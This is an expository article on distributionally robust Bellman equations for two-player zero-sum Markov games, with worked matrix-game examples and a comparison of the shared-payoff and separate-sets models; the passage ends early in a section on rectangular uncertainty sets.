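# Distributionally robust Bellman equations for two-player zero-sum Markov games

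## What is a zero-sum Markov game, and what does its Bellman equation compute?

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, two opponents act repeatedly in a shared environment. At each step both choose an action, one collects a reward at the other's expense, and the environment moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on both actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game". It was the first general model of dynamic games, according to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018), and economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used it. Solving the game means finding the value of every state, which is the total reward the first player can secure from there against a capable opponent. The usual method is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which computes a state's value from the immediate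 reward and the values of the states that may follow.

The ordinary Bellman equation treats the transition probabilities as exact, which they rarely are. A distributionally robust Bellman equation considers a set of possible probabilities around an estimate and values each choice by the least favourable member of that set. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, give the example of a defender who faces both a strategic attacker and system failures of uncertain frequency. The robust equation combines two older ideas, Shapley's treatment of games with known probabilities and a robust equation for a single decision-maker who does not know the probabilities.

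### One state, one move

The simplest zero-sum game has one state and lasts one step. The max-player picks a row $a$ of a payoff matrix $M$, the min-player picks a column $b$ without seeing that choice, and the min-player then pays the max-player $M(a,b)$.

*Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens with a betting game of this kind. One player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. A chooser who always picks the same hand is guaranteed nothing, because the coins may be in the other. A hider who always uses the left hand loses at most 1. Randomising closes the gap between these guarantees of 0 and 1. A hider who uses the left hand with probability 2/3 loses 2/3 on average whichever hand the chooser picks, and a chooser who picks left with probability 2/3 wins 2/3 on average wherever the coins are. A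 strategy that randomises like this is called a *mixed* strategy.

The gap closes in every finite zero-sum game. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved this as the minimax theorem. With $p$ for the max-player's mixed strategy and $q$ for the min-player's,

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b)\;=\;\min_{q}\max_{p}\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b).$$

The left side is the most the max-player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest limit the min-player can put on the loss. Their common number is the *value* of the game. Before this result was proved, Émile Borel suspected that some games might have no value even with mixed strategies, according to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. In a zero-sum matrix game, a pair of strategies is optimal for both players exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.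 Each player can therefore find an optimal strategy without knowing which optimal strategy the opponent will use.

For two actions each, there is a formula. First look for a *saddle point*, an entry that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. If there is one, both players simply play it and its entry is the value. If there is none, both players must mix, and each mixes so that the opponent's two actions pay equally well. Suppose the max-player plays row 1 with probability $p_1$. The two columns then pay $p_1m_{11}+(1-p_1)m_{21}$ and $p_1m_{12}+(1-p_1)m_{22}$. Setting these equal, and doing the same for the min-player's probability $q_1$ of column 1, gives

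$$p_1=\frac{m_{22}-m_{21}}{D},\qquad q_1=\frac{m_{22}-m_{12}}{D},\qquad \text{value}=\frac{m_{11}m_{22}-m_{12}m_{21}}{D},$$

where $D=m_{11}+m_{22}-m_{12}-m_{21}$. Karlin and Peres work through the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 4). Here $D=6$, the max-player plays each row half the time, the min-player plays column 1 two thirds of the time, and the value is 2.

The check for a saddle point is necessary because the formula can give the wrong value when one exists. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0) has a saddle point at the top left, so its value is 2, but the formula gives a value of 1.5 and an impossible probability of 1.5 for column 1. For more than two actions, a linear program replaces the formula.

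### Many states, many moves

A Markov game has a matrix game at every state, and transitions between states link these games. It has a finite set of states, a finite set $\mathcal A$ of actions for the max-player and $\mathcal B$ for the min-player, a reward $r_h(s,a,b)$ between 0 and 1, and a *kernel* $P$. The kernel gives the probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)$ that the next state is $s'$ when the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$. The subscript $h$ is the step number, since rewards and probabilities may change over time. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions simultaneously, and then learn what the other did.

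A game either lasts $H$ steps, called the *horizon*, or never ends. We can assume rewards lie between 0 and 1, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best policies unchanged. An endless game needs a *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so the total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

A policy tells a player how to act. The max-player's policy $\mu$ assigns to each step and state a probability distribution $\mu_h(\cdot\mid s)$ over $\mathcal A$, and the min-player's policy $\nu$ does the same over $\mathcal B$. Policies of this form are *Markov*, meaning they depend only on the current state and the step number. A Markov policy that does not depend on the step number is *stationary*. A player could condition on the whole history, but would gain nothing by it. Renault (2019), in *A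 tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, shows that both players have optimal Markov policies when the number of steps is fixed, and optimal stationary ones in the discounted game.

Fix a pair of policies and a kernel, and two functions record how the max-player fares. The value $V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ onward, starting at state $s$. The Q-function $Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is the same total when the players take actions $a$ and $b$ at step $h$ and follow their policies afterwards. Each determines the other:

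$$Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\mu,\nu}(s'),$$

$$V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\sum_{a,b}\mu_h(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b),$$

with $V_{H+1}^{\mu,\nu}=0$ because nothing remains to be earned after the last step. These equations only evaluate a given pair of policies. The min-player's expected total is the negative of the max-player's, so one pair of functions serves both.

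### Shapley's equation

To find the best policies, Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, applied von Neumann's theorem at every state. In present-day notation, the optimal value satisfies

$$V_h(s)=\max_{p}\min_{q}\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\,Q_h(s,a,b),$$

$$Q_h(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

The matrix $Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ gives the payoffs of a one-shot game called the *stage game* at $s$. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the *continuation value*, which is the expected value of the next state. For each state and step, the Bellman equation computes the expected total reward from then on that the max-player can guarantee against any opponent and that the min-player can prevent the max-player from exceeding. Together, the optimal mixed strategies of the stage games form the optimal policies.

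With a finite horizon, the equation can be solved by *backward induction*. At the last step, the continuation value is zero, so the stage games contain only immediate rewards, and solving them gives $V_H$ at every state. These values are used to form the stage games at step $H-1$, and the process repeats back to the first step. This requires solving one matrix game per state and step.

Renault proves that this gives the right answer as follows. Let $v$ be the value of the stage game at some state. The max-player can guarantee at least $v$ by playing optimally in that stage game and then in the shorter game that follows. The min-player can do the same and concede at most $v$, so the value of the longer game is $v$.

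One of Renault's examples illustrates the procedure. The outcome is still undecided in only one state, where each player has two actions. If both choose action 1, the max-player earns nothing and play continues from the same state. If exactly one chooses action 2, the max-player earns 1 at this step and every later one. If both choose action 2, the max-player earns nothing at this step or any later one. Renault averages rewards over the steps, but the table gives totals. The 2×2 formula produces each row from the one above it.

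| Steps left | Both play 1 | Only one plays 2 | Both play 2 | Value | Probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| 3 | 8/7 | 3 | 0 | 63/34 ≈ 1.85 | 21/34 ≈ 0.62 |

The game is symmetric, so the last column applies to both players. The best mixture shifts only because the continuation values change, since the immediate rewards are the same in every row. A max-player who considered only immediate rewards would play each action half the time at every step. With three steps left, that mixture guarantees only 1.5, even with optimal play afterwards, because the min-player can choose action 2.

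When play never ends there is no last step to start from, and the same unknown $V$ appears on both sides:

$$V(s)=\max_{p}\min_{q}\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big].$$

In the example with $\gamma=0.9$, earning 1 forever is worth 10, so the stage game has rows $(0.9V,\,10)$ and $(10,\,0)$. The formula for the value of a 2×2 game turns the Bellman equation into $V=100/(20-0.9V)$, a quadratic with roots of about 7.60 and 14.62. Since no play can earn more than 10, the value is about 7.60. Larger games are solved by repeated updating, which converges because the discount shrinks the error at each pass.

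In Shapley's paper, the game has a positive chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players do, instead of a discount factor (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*). If that chance is always at least $\kappa$ and no payoff exceeds $m$, the expected total payoff is at most $m/\kappa$. A constant stopping chance of $1-\gamma$ is equivalent to discounting by $\gamma$, because the game continues for the next $t$ steps with probability $\gamma^t$.

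### Where the kernel goes wrong

Everything so far takes $P$ as given. In applications, it has to be estimated from data or simulated, and either method can be inaccurate. Estimates from limited data are noisy, especially for rare events. Simulators leave out parts of the real environment. The environment may also change after the data were collected, so a kernel that was once accurate no longer is. The estimated or simulated kernel is the *nominal kernel*, written $P^0$, and solving the game as if $P^0$ were true gives the *nominal solution*.

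*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) constructs a game in which a very small error can change the outcome. A fisherman interacts with a law-enforcement agency, the state counts his punishments so far, and he loses his licence at 100. The equilibrium computed in the paper leads to no punishment when the environment's single parameter is 0.051, but to a revoked licence when it is 0.049. Telling two such settings apart takes a lot of data, since estimating a probability of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.001 requires about 47,500 observations.

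Unlike the fishing game, which is not zero-sum, zero-sum games have values that cannot jump. Kalogiannis's notes use the fact that changing every entry of a matrix by at most $\epsilon$ changes its value by at most $\epsilon$. The *total variation* (TV) distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences, which is the probability mass one would have to move to turn one into the other. If each row of the kernel is off by a TV distance of at most $\epsilon$, applying the matrix fact backward from the last step bounds the error in the value of an $H$-step game by $\epsilon H(H-1)/2$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $H=100$, that is about 5 points out of a possible 100. This is an upper limit, and the error in many games will be much smaller.

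The policies are more sensitive to payoff errors than the values are. An optimal mixture balances the payoffs so that the opponent is indifferent between actions, and an error in one payoff can upset that balance and give the opponent a better reply. Suppose the 4 in the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 4) is really a 3. The half-and-half mixture now guarantees only 1.5, since the min-player can always play column 2. A max-player who knew the true matrix would play row 1 with probability 0.4 and guarantee 1.8.

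### One decision-maker and an uncertain kernel

Operations researchers first dealt with this problem in a setting without an opponent. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov game in which only one player has a choice to make. Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), replaced the single kernel with an *uncertainty set*, the collection of kernels that the decision-maker considers possible. A common choice contains every distribution within some distance of the nominal one:

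$$\mathcal U^{\sigma}(s,a)=\big\{P:\ \mathrm{TV}\big(P,\,P^0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\sigma\big\}.$$

The number $\sigma$ is the *radius* of the set. TV is one of several distances in use; Zhou and Wei also list the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences. The decision-maker looks for the policy with the best return under the worst kernel in the set, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U^{\sigma}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

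The infimum, called the *robust backup*, is the lowest expected next-state value over the set. At $\sigma=0$ it equals the ordinary expectation. This form of the equation assumes that the worst kernel can be chosen separately for each state and action, a condition called *rectangularity*.

The radius can change which action is best. Suppose two steps remain, without discounting, and the next state is either good, with a final reward of 1, or bad, with a final reward of 0. Action 1 gives no reward now and reaches the good state with nominal probability 0.6. Action 2 gives a reward of 0.5 now and always leads to the bad state. Under the nominal kernel, action 1 is better, with a value of 0.6 against 0.5. With a TV radius of 0.2, the worst kernel moves 0.2 of probability from the good state to the bad one, so the value of action 1 drops to 0.4. The value of action 2 stays at 0.5 because it already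 leads to the bad state. The robust choice switches from action 1 to action 2 once the radius passes 0.1.

Researchers often describe the infimum as the move of an imagined opponent, *nature*, who picks the worst kernel in the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, takes this literally and identifies robust MDPs with a certain type of two-player game. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, develop algorithms for Markov games that carry over to robust MDPs. In both models the solution is a saddle point. They differ computationally in the update at each state, which solves a matrix game in a Markov game and, for most common uncertainty sets, a convex optimisation problem in a robust MDP.

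In a game with two opponents and an uncertain kernel, nature therefore acts as a third player that chooses the kernel. A kernel that is bad for the max-player is good for the min-player, so replacing the ordinary expectation in Shapley's stage game with a robust backup also requires specifying whose worst case to use. Zhou and Wei score both players by one worst-case return, whereas *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each player its own uncertainty set and its own worst case. Either model must specify the set of kernels and its radius for each player, whose return nature worsens, the matching value and Q-function, and what counts as an equilibrium if the two players' scores no longer add up to zero.

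## What does each player assume about the uncertain transitions?

Take one pair of policies, $\mu$ for the max-player and $\nu$ for the min-player, and let the kernel vary. Every kernel $P$ gives the pair an expected total reward $V_h^{\mu,\nu,P}(s)$, which the max-player wants to be high and the min-player wants to be low. A cautious max-player plans for the lowest total that any kernel in its uncertainty set can produce. A cautious min-player plans for the highest. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define the two players' robust functions accordingly:

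$$V_h^{+}(s)=\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U^{\sigma^+}}V_h^{\mu,\nu,P}(s),\qquad Q_h^{+}(s,a,b)=\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U^{\sigma^+}}Q_h^{\mu,\nu,P}(s,a,b),$$

$$V_h^{-}(s)=\sup_{P\in\,\mathcal U^{\sigma^-}}V_h^{\mu,\nu,P}(s),\qquad Q_h^{-}(s,a,b)=\sup_{P\in\,\mathcal U^{\sigma^-}}Q_h^{\mu,\nu,P}(s,a,b).$$

$V^+$ and $Q^+$ belong to the max-player, and $V^-$ and $Q^-$ belong to the min-player. Both uncertainty sets are centred on the nominal kernel $P^0$, but their radii $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ can differ, since one player may trust $P^0$ more than the other does.

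All four functions measure the max-player's reward, so a large $V^-$ is bad for the min-player. Some papers use a different sign convention. Shi and colleagues, for example, score each player by its own reward and take an infimum for everyone. The min-player's reward is the negative of the max-player's, and the infimum of $-V$ is minus the supremum of $V$, so the min-player's value in their notation is $-V^-$.

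For a fixed pair of policies, both functions follow a backward recursion that starts from zero after the last step:

$$Q_h^{+}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U_h^{\sigma^+}(s,a,b)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{h+1}^{+}(s'),$$

$$Q_h^{-}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sup_{P\in\,\mathcal U_h^{\sigma^-}(s,a,b)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{h+1}^{-}(s'),$$

$$V_h^{\pm}(s)=\sum_{a,b}\mu_h(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^{\pm}(s,a,b).$$

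The robust evaluation equations differ from those of an ordinary Markov game only in replacing the expectation with a robust backup. In the definitions, nature picks the whole transition kernel at once, while in the recursion it picks each row separately, for a given step, state and pair of actions. The two agree when the uncertainty set is rectangular, and *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) proves the recursion for every player by induction from the last step.

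### A stage game worked by hand

Suppose one move remains. Each player has two actions, and there is no immediate reward. The game then moves to a win, draw or loss state, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 to the max-player. These values are certain, so the players are unsure only about which state comes next. Both use a TV radius of 0.2, which lets nature move up to 0.2 of probability between these states.

After $(a_1,b_1)$ the nominal probabilities of win, draw and loss are (0.8, 0, 0.2), so the nominal expected value is 0.8. The worst kernel for the max-player moves 0.2 from win to loss, which gives (0.6, 0, 0.4) and a value of 0.6. The worst kernel for the min-player moves 0.2 from loss to win, which makes a win certain and gives a value of 1.0. Similarly, the nominal value after $(a_1,b_2)$ is 0.4, which falls to 0.2 under the worst kernel for the max-player and rises to 0.6 under the worst kernel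 for the min-player.

Under the nominal kernel, $(a_2,b_1)$ always leads to a draw. Nature can shift 0.2 of the probability from a draw to a loss or to a win. Since a draw is half a point from either outcome, the entry moves only 0.1 in either direction.

At $(a_2,b_2)$, nature can hurt the max-player more than the min-player. The nominal probabilities of win, draw and loss are (0.2, 0.8, 0), so the value is 0.6. Nature hurts the max-player most by moving the 0.2 from win to loss, which lowers the value by 0.2. Moving 0.2 from draw to loss would lower it by only 0.1. The probability of loss is already zero, so to hurt the min-player nature can only move probability from draw to win, which raises the value by 0.1.

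| Actions | Nominal kernel | Worst for the max-player | Worst for the min-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1,b_1$ | (0.8, 0, 0.2): 0.8 | (0.6, 0, 0.4): 0.6 | (1, 0, 0): 1.0 |
| $a_1,b_2$ | (0.4, 0, 0.6): 0.4 | (0.2, 0, 0.8): 0.2 | (0.6, 0, 0.4): 0.6 |
| $a_2,b_1$ | (0, 1, 0): 0.5 | (0, 0.8, 0.2): 0.4 | (0.2, 0.8, 0): 0.6 |
| $a_2,b_2$ | (0.2, 0.8, 0): 0.6 | (0, 0.8, 0.2): 0.4 | (0.4, 0.6, 0): 0.7 |

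With $a_1$ as the top row and $b_1$ as the left column, the three payoff matrices are

$$Q^0=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.5&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^-=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.6\\0.6&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

These numbers depend on the shape of the set as well as its radius. A TV set lets nature send probability to states that the nominal kernel never reaches, as it does after $(a_2,b_1)$. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, rule this out by giving each transition probability an interval and requiring each transition to be either impossible under every kernel or bounded below by a positive number. With sets of that kind, a draw that is certain under the nominal kernel would stay certain, and the entry for $(a_2,b_1)$ would be 0.5 in all three matrices.

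### Choosing policies

The recursion above evaluates a given pair of policies. To choose policies, each player optimises against every opponent as well as every kernel. With a star for optimal values, the max-player's equation is

$$V_h^{\star+}(s)=\max_{p}\min_{q}\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U_h^{\sigma^+}(s,a,b)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V_{h+1}^{\star+}(s')\Big],$$

and the min-player's is

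$$V_h^{\star-}(s)=\min_{q}\max_{p}\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\sup_{P\in\,\mathcal U_h^{\sigma^-}(s,a,b)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V_{h+1}^{\star-}(s')\Big].$$

The infimum and the supremum sit inside the brackets, so each bracket is a single number for each pair of actions. These numbers form an ordinary matrix game, so by von Neumann's theorem the order of the max and the min makes no difference in either equation. $V^{\star+}$ and $V^{\star-}$ are the players' *security values*. The max-player can guarantee at least $V^{\star+}$ against every opponent and every kernel in its set, and the min-player can hold the total to $V^{\star-}$ or less against every opponent and every kernel in its own set.

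In the example, the nominal matrix and $Q^-$ have no saddle point, so the 2×2 formula from the previous section applies, with $D=0.5$ in both cases. $Q^+$ has a saddle point at $(a_2,b_2)$, with value 0.4.

| Payoff matrix | Value | Probability of $a_1$ | Probability of $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $Q^+$ | 0.40 | 0 | anything up to 0.5 |
| $Q^-$ | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

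A max-player who wants security takes its mixture from the robust $Q^+$ row and always plays $a_2$. A min-player who wants security takes its mixture from the robust $Q^-$ row and plays $b_1$ with probability $1/5$. The other mixture in each row describes the opponent that the player is guarding against.

Guarding against the worst case weakens each player's guarantee if the nominal kernel is correct. For the max-player, always playing $a_2$ guarantees 0.50 under the nominal kernel and 0.40 in the worst case, while the nominal mixture guarantees 0.56 and 0.36. For the min-player, the cautious mixture concedes at most 0.58 under the nominal kernel and 0.68 in the worst case, while the nominal mixture concedes at most 0.56 and 0.76. In this example, the min-player's guarantee is therefore only 0.02 worse under the nominal kernel and 0.08 better in the worst case.

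### Why the nominal value lies in between

The three values in the table come out in increasing order, 0.40, 0.56 and 0.68. This always happens:

$$V_h^{\star+}(s)\;\le\;V_h^{\star 0}(s)\;\le\;V_h^{\star-}(s),$$

where $V^{\star0}$ is the optimal value under the nominal kernel. The proof runs backward from the end of the game, where all three are zero. Suppose the ordering holds at step $h+1$. The nominal kernel belongs to both uncertainty sets, so the infimum of the expected next value is no higher than the nominal expectation, and the supremum is no lower. The continuation values inside those expectations are already in the right order, so every entry of $Q_h^{\star+}$ is at most the matching nominal entry, which is at most the matching entry of $Q_h^{\star-}$. Raising entries of a matrix game can never lower its value, because every pair of mixtures then pays at least as much as before.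 The ordering therefore holds at step $h$ too.

The argument relies only on the nominal kernel being in both sets, so the value of the game under any other kernel in both sets also lies between $V^{\star+}$ and $V^{\star-}$. In the example, if the true kernel is within 0.2 of the nominal one at every pair of actions, the value of the game is between 0.40 and 0.68.

The earlier bound on the error from a wrong kernel also limits the width of this interval, with $\sigma^++\sigma^-$ in place of $\epsilon$:

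$$V_1^{\star-}(s)-V_1^{\star+}(s)\;\le\;(\sigma^++\sigma^-)\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

In the example, both radii are 0.2 and next-state values lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can be at most 0.4. It is actually 0.28. The gap shrinks if either player becomes more confident, which means using a smaller radius. For example, reducing the min-player's radius to 0.1 lowers $V^{\star-}$ to 0.62 and leaves $V^{\star+}$ unchanged.

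Each player's caution accumulates over successive steps. Suppose that one step earlier, whatever the players do, the game reaches the stage game above with nominal probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a loss. The nominal value is half of 0.56, or 0.28. The max-player assumes a 0.3 chance of reaching the stage game and values that game at 0.40, which gives 0.12. The min-player assumes a 0.7 chance and values the game at 0.68, which gives 0.476. The gap between the players' values grows from 0.28 to 0.356, although the most that either player could win has shrunk on average, because each player is pessimistic both about reaching the stage game and about what happens in it.

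### One worst case for both players

Besides $V^+$ and $V^-$, a game needs a rule for scoring both players when they play against each other. Papers on robust zero-sum games use two different rules under very similar names.

The *shared-payoff model* scores both players by one number, which Zhou and Wei write as $J(\mu,\nu)=V_1^{+}(s_1)$, the max-player's robust value at the initial state $s_1$. The max-player tries to raise $J$, while the min-player and nature both try to lower it. The model has one uncertainty set with one radius and does not use $V^-$. Because both players share the payoff $J$, the game stays zero-sum, and the max-player's optimal equation above solves it for both. In the example, both players use $Q^+$. The max-player plays $a_2$, the min-player plays $b_1$ at most half the time, and the value is 0.40.

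For total variation (TV) uncertainty sets, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves that this model keeps the main properties of Shapley's game. Some pair of Markov policies is a saddle point of the robust value at every state and step, so max-min equals min-max. At each state, the players' equilibrium mixed strategies solve the matrix game with payoffs $Q^{\star+}$.

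The same paper warns against directly merging the min-player and nature into one opponent in a standard zero-sum game. They have the same goal but move with different information, because the min-player chooses $b$ without seeing $a$, whereas nature's worst row depends on both. If the min-player plays $b_1$ in the example, nature moves probability from win to loss after $a_1$ but from draw to loss after $a_2$. A merged opponent that had to commit to one such shift before seeing the max-player's action would be weaker than nature.

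He and Parker avoid this problem by enlarging the game. They add an intermediate state for every state and pair of actions, which the players reach with certainty when they choose those actions. There, nature sees both actions and picks the next-state distribution, while the max-player has no move. Because nature now moves at its own states, after the players, it can form a single coalition with the min-player. With interval sets, nature only needs the corners of each set, so it has finitely many moves. The result is an ordinary two-player zero-sum Markov game with the same value, and existing solvers apply to it.

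The shared model protects only the max-player, who can secure 0.40 under every kernel in the set. The min-player cannot hold the return down to 0.40 under every kernel, because the game is worth 0.56 under the nominal kernel. He and Parker's definition of a robust optimal strategy nevertheless requires player 2 to keep the expected return at or below the robust value for every opponent and every kernel. By the ordering above, no strategy can meet this requirement when $V^{\star+}$ is strictly below the nominal value. The max-player's guarantee and the Bellman equation do not depend on this requirement.

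The min-player's policy from a shared-payoff solution is therefore a poor guide for someone playing as the min-player. In the example, every probability of $b_1$ from 0 to 0.5 is equally good under the shared payoff, but the min-player's worst case ranges from 0.68 to 0.80 over that interval. To protect the min-player, one should solve the mirror-image game, in which nature sides with the max-player and both players are evaluated by $V^-$. That game is also zero-sum, and its value in the example is 0.68.

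### A worst case for each player

The *separate-sets model* scores the max-player by $V^+$ and the min-player by $V^-$. It goes back to *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* (Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall, 2011), which allows any number of players and uncertainty about payoffs as well as transitions. Each player takes the others' strategies as given and assumes that nature will choose the payoffs and transitions that are worst for that player. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) brought the model into machine learning. In that version, nature can use a different policy against each agent. Shi and colleagues count one nature per agent, so a game with $n$ agents becomes one with $2n$.

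The two scores no longer cancel. Write $J_P$ for the expected total reward under kernel $P$. The min-player's own payoff under that kernel is $-J_P$, and its worst case is

$$\inf_{P}\,(-J_P)\;=\;-\sup_{P}\,J_P .$$

The two players' worst-case payoffs add up to $V^+-V^-$, which is negative unless the uncertainty hurts neither player. They would cancel only if the min-player's worst case were $-\inf_P J_P$. Under the nominal mixtures from the example, with $a_1$ played 20% of the time and $b_1$ 40%, the max-player's worst case is 0.392 and the min-player's is a payment of 0.68. Each value is correct for that player, but no single kernel produces both.

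The robust game is a *general-sum* game, one in which a change of policy can help or hurt both players at once. The players' scores add up to −0.4 in both cells of the top row, to −0.2 after $(a_2,b_1)$ and to −0.3 after $(a_2,b_2)$. If the total were the same in every cell, the game would still behave like a zero-sum game, because subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change its preferences. But the total depends on how much the uncertainty matters in each cell, so two otherwise opposed players share an interest in predictable transitions.

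The name "separate sets" can mislead because, as Kardeş and colleagues point out, the zero-sum property can fail even when both players use the same uncertainty set. This can happen because the players can have different worst-case kernels in that set. Setting $\sigma^-=0$ does not recover the shared-payoff model. A min-player with a radius of zero trusts the nominal kernel and judges its options by $Q^0$, whereas the min-player of the shared-payoff model judges them by $Q^+$, as if it could count on nature's help. The two models coincide when there is no uncertainty, and otherwise only in special cases.

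Kardeş and colleagues show how much the players' expectations can differ in a game between an internet service provider, which sets the speed of a server, and a router, which decides how fast to admit packets. The router pays the provider a holding cost for packets in the system, along with other charges, and the provider also pays the router. All payments are between the two, so the game is zero-sum. The system holds at most 30 packets. The provider can aim to serve one packet every 11 seconds or every 20, but the actual service time varies unpredictably around the target.

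The provider earns more when packets pile up, so its worst case is a fast server that empties the queue, while the router's worst case is a slow server. Kardeş and colleagues computed a robust equilibrium for five widths of the service-time interval, from 2 to 18 seconds. Starting from an empty system, the provider's worst-case profit and the router's worst-case cost were as follows.

| Width of the service-time interval | Provider's worst-case profit | Router's worst-case cost | Difference |
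|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,185.3 | 1,192.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 seconds | 1,175.4 | 1,210.5 | about 35 |
| 18 seconds | 1,168.8 | 1,232.9 | 64.1 |

Without uncertainty, the profit and the cost would be equal. In a game where nature controls only the service time, they differ by under 1% in the easiest case and about 5% in the hardest.

Without the zero-sum property, each state has two payoff matrices, $Q^+$ for the max-player and $-Q^-$ for the min-player, so the linear program that solves a zero-sum stage game no longer applies. There may be several equilibria with different values, and finding even one is much harder in general. Each player can still compute its own security value from one matrix per state, without knowing the other's worst-case assumptions, but the resulting pair of security policies need not be an equilibrium.

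The main papers differ in what they treat as uncertain and in whose worst case counts.

| Work | Uncertain quantities | Min-player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Wei | Transitions, one radius | Same infimum as the max-player |
| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* | Transitions, one TV radius | Same infimum as the max-player |
| He and Parker, zero-sum case | Transitions, as intervals | Same infimum as the max-player |
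| Kardeş and colleagues | Payoffs and transitions, sets known to all players | Its own worst case |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rewards and transitions (algorithms for rewards only) | Its own worst case |
| Shi and colleagues | Transitions, one radius per player | Its own worst case |
| Li and colleagues | Transitions, radii $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ | Its own worst case |

He and Parker use another rule for games that are not zero-sum. Under their rule, nature picks the kernel that minimises the players' combined payoff. This rule cannot single out a kernel in a zero-sum game, because the combined payoff is zero under every kernel.

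### Which model fits which situation

The shared-payoff model suits problems in which one side needs a guarantee and the other is only a threat. The standard case is the defender described by Zhou and Wei, who faces an attacker and uncertain failures at once. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* lists security games, competitive resource allocation and operations planning, where the uncertainty may come from volatile demand or a poor model. Formal verification involves similar problems, such as He and Parker's example of showing that a drone reaches its target safely with at least 95% probability, whatever other aircraft do. These problems don't require a realistic account of what the attacker believes about the failure rate. The defender's guarantee still holds if the attacker is also unsure.

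The separate-sets model suits problems in which both players must act under uncertainty and neither can assume the transitions will be favourable, as with the provider and the router. Zhang and colleagues were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in simulation perform poorly on a real track. They also discuss self-driving cars in city traffic, where no car knows the others' rewards or the exact transition probabilities. Two racing teams with the same simulator would both worry about tyre grip, but a slippery corner that ruins one team's strategy may suit the other's. Each team can also choose how much uncertainty to guard against, so a team that has driven the track for years can use a small radius and a newcomer a large one.

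The choice of model matters most to anyone who will use the min-player's policy. Both models compute the max-player's security value from $Q^+$, so they give the same number, 0.40 in the example. They differ in how the min-player behaves. In the shared-payoff model, the min-player accepts any mixture that exploits the max-player's worst kernel. In the separate-sets model, the min-player guards against a different kernel, which the max-player must work out to predict the min-player's behaviour.

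## Why can the worst case be taken one step at a time, and does the order of moves matter?

The recursion in the previous section finds the worst row of the kernel separately for each step, state and pair of actions. If nature cannot choose each row independently of the others, the recursion may give a value that no kernel in the set produces. This independence also determines whether the value of the shared-payoff model depends on the order of moves.

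### Independent rows

Let $\mathcal U_h(s,a,b)$ be the set of rows that nature may use at step $h$ when the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$. An uncertainty set is *rectangular over states and both actions* if every combination of allowed rows is an allowed kernel:

$$\mathcal U=\prod_{h,s,a,b}\mathcal U_h(s,a,b).$$

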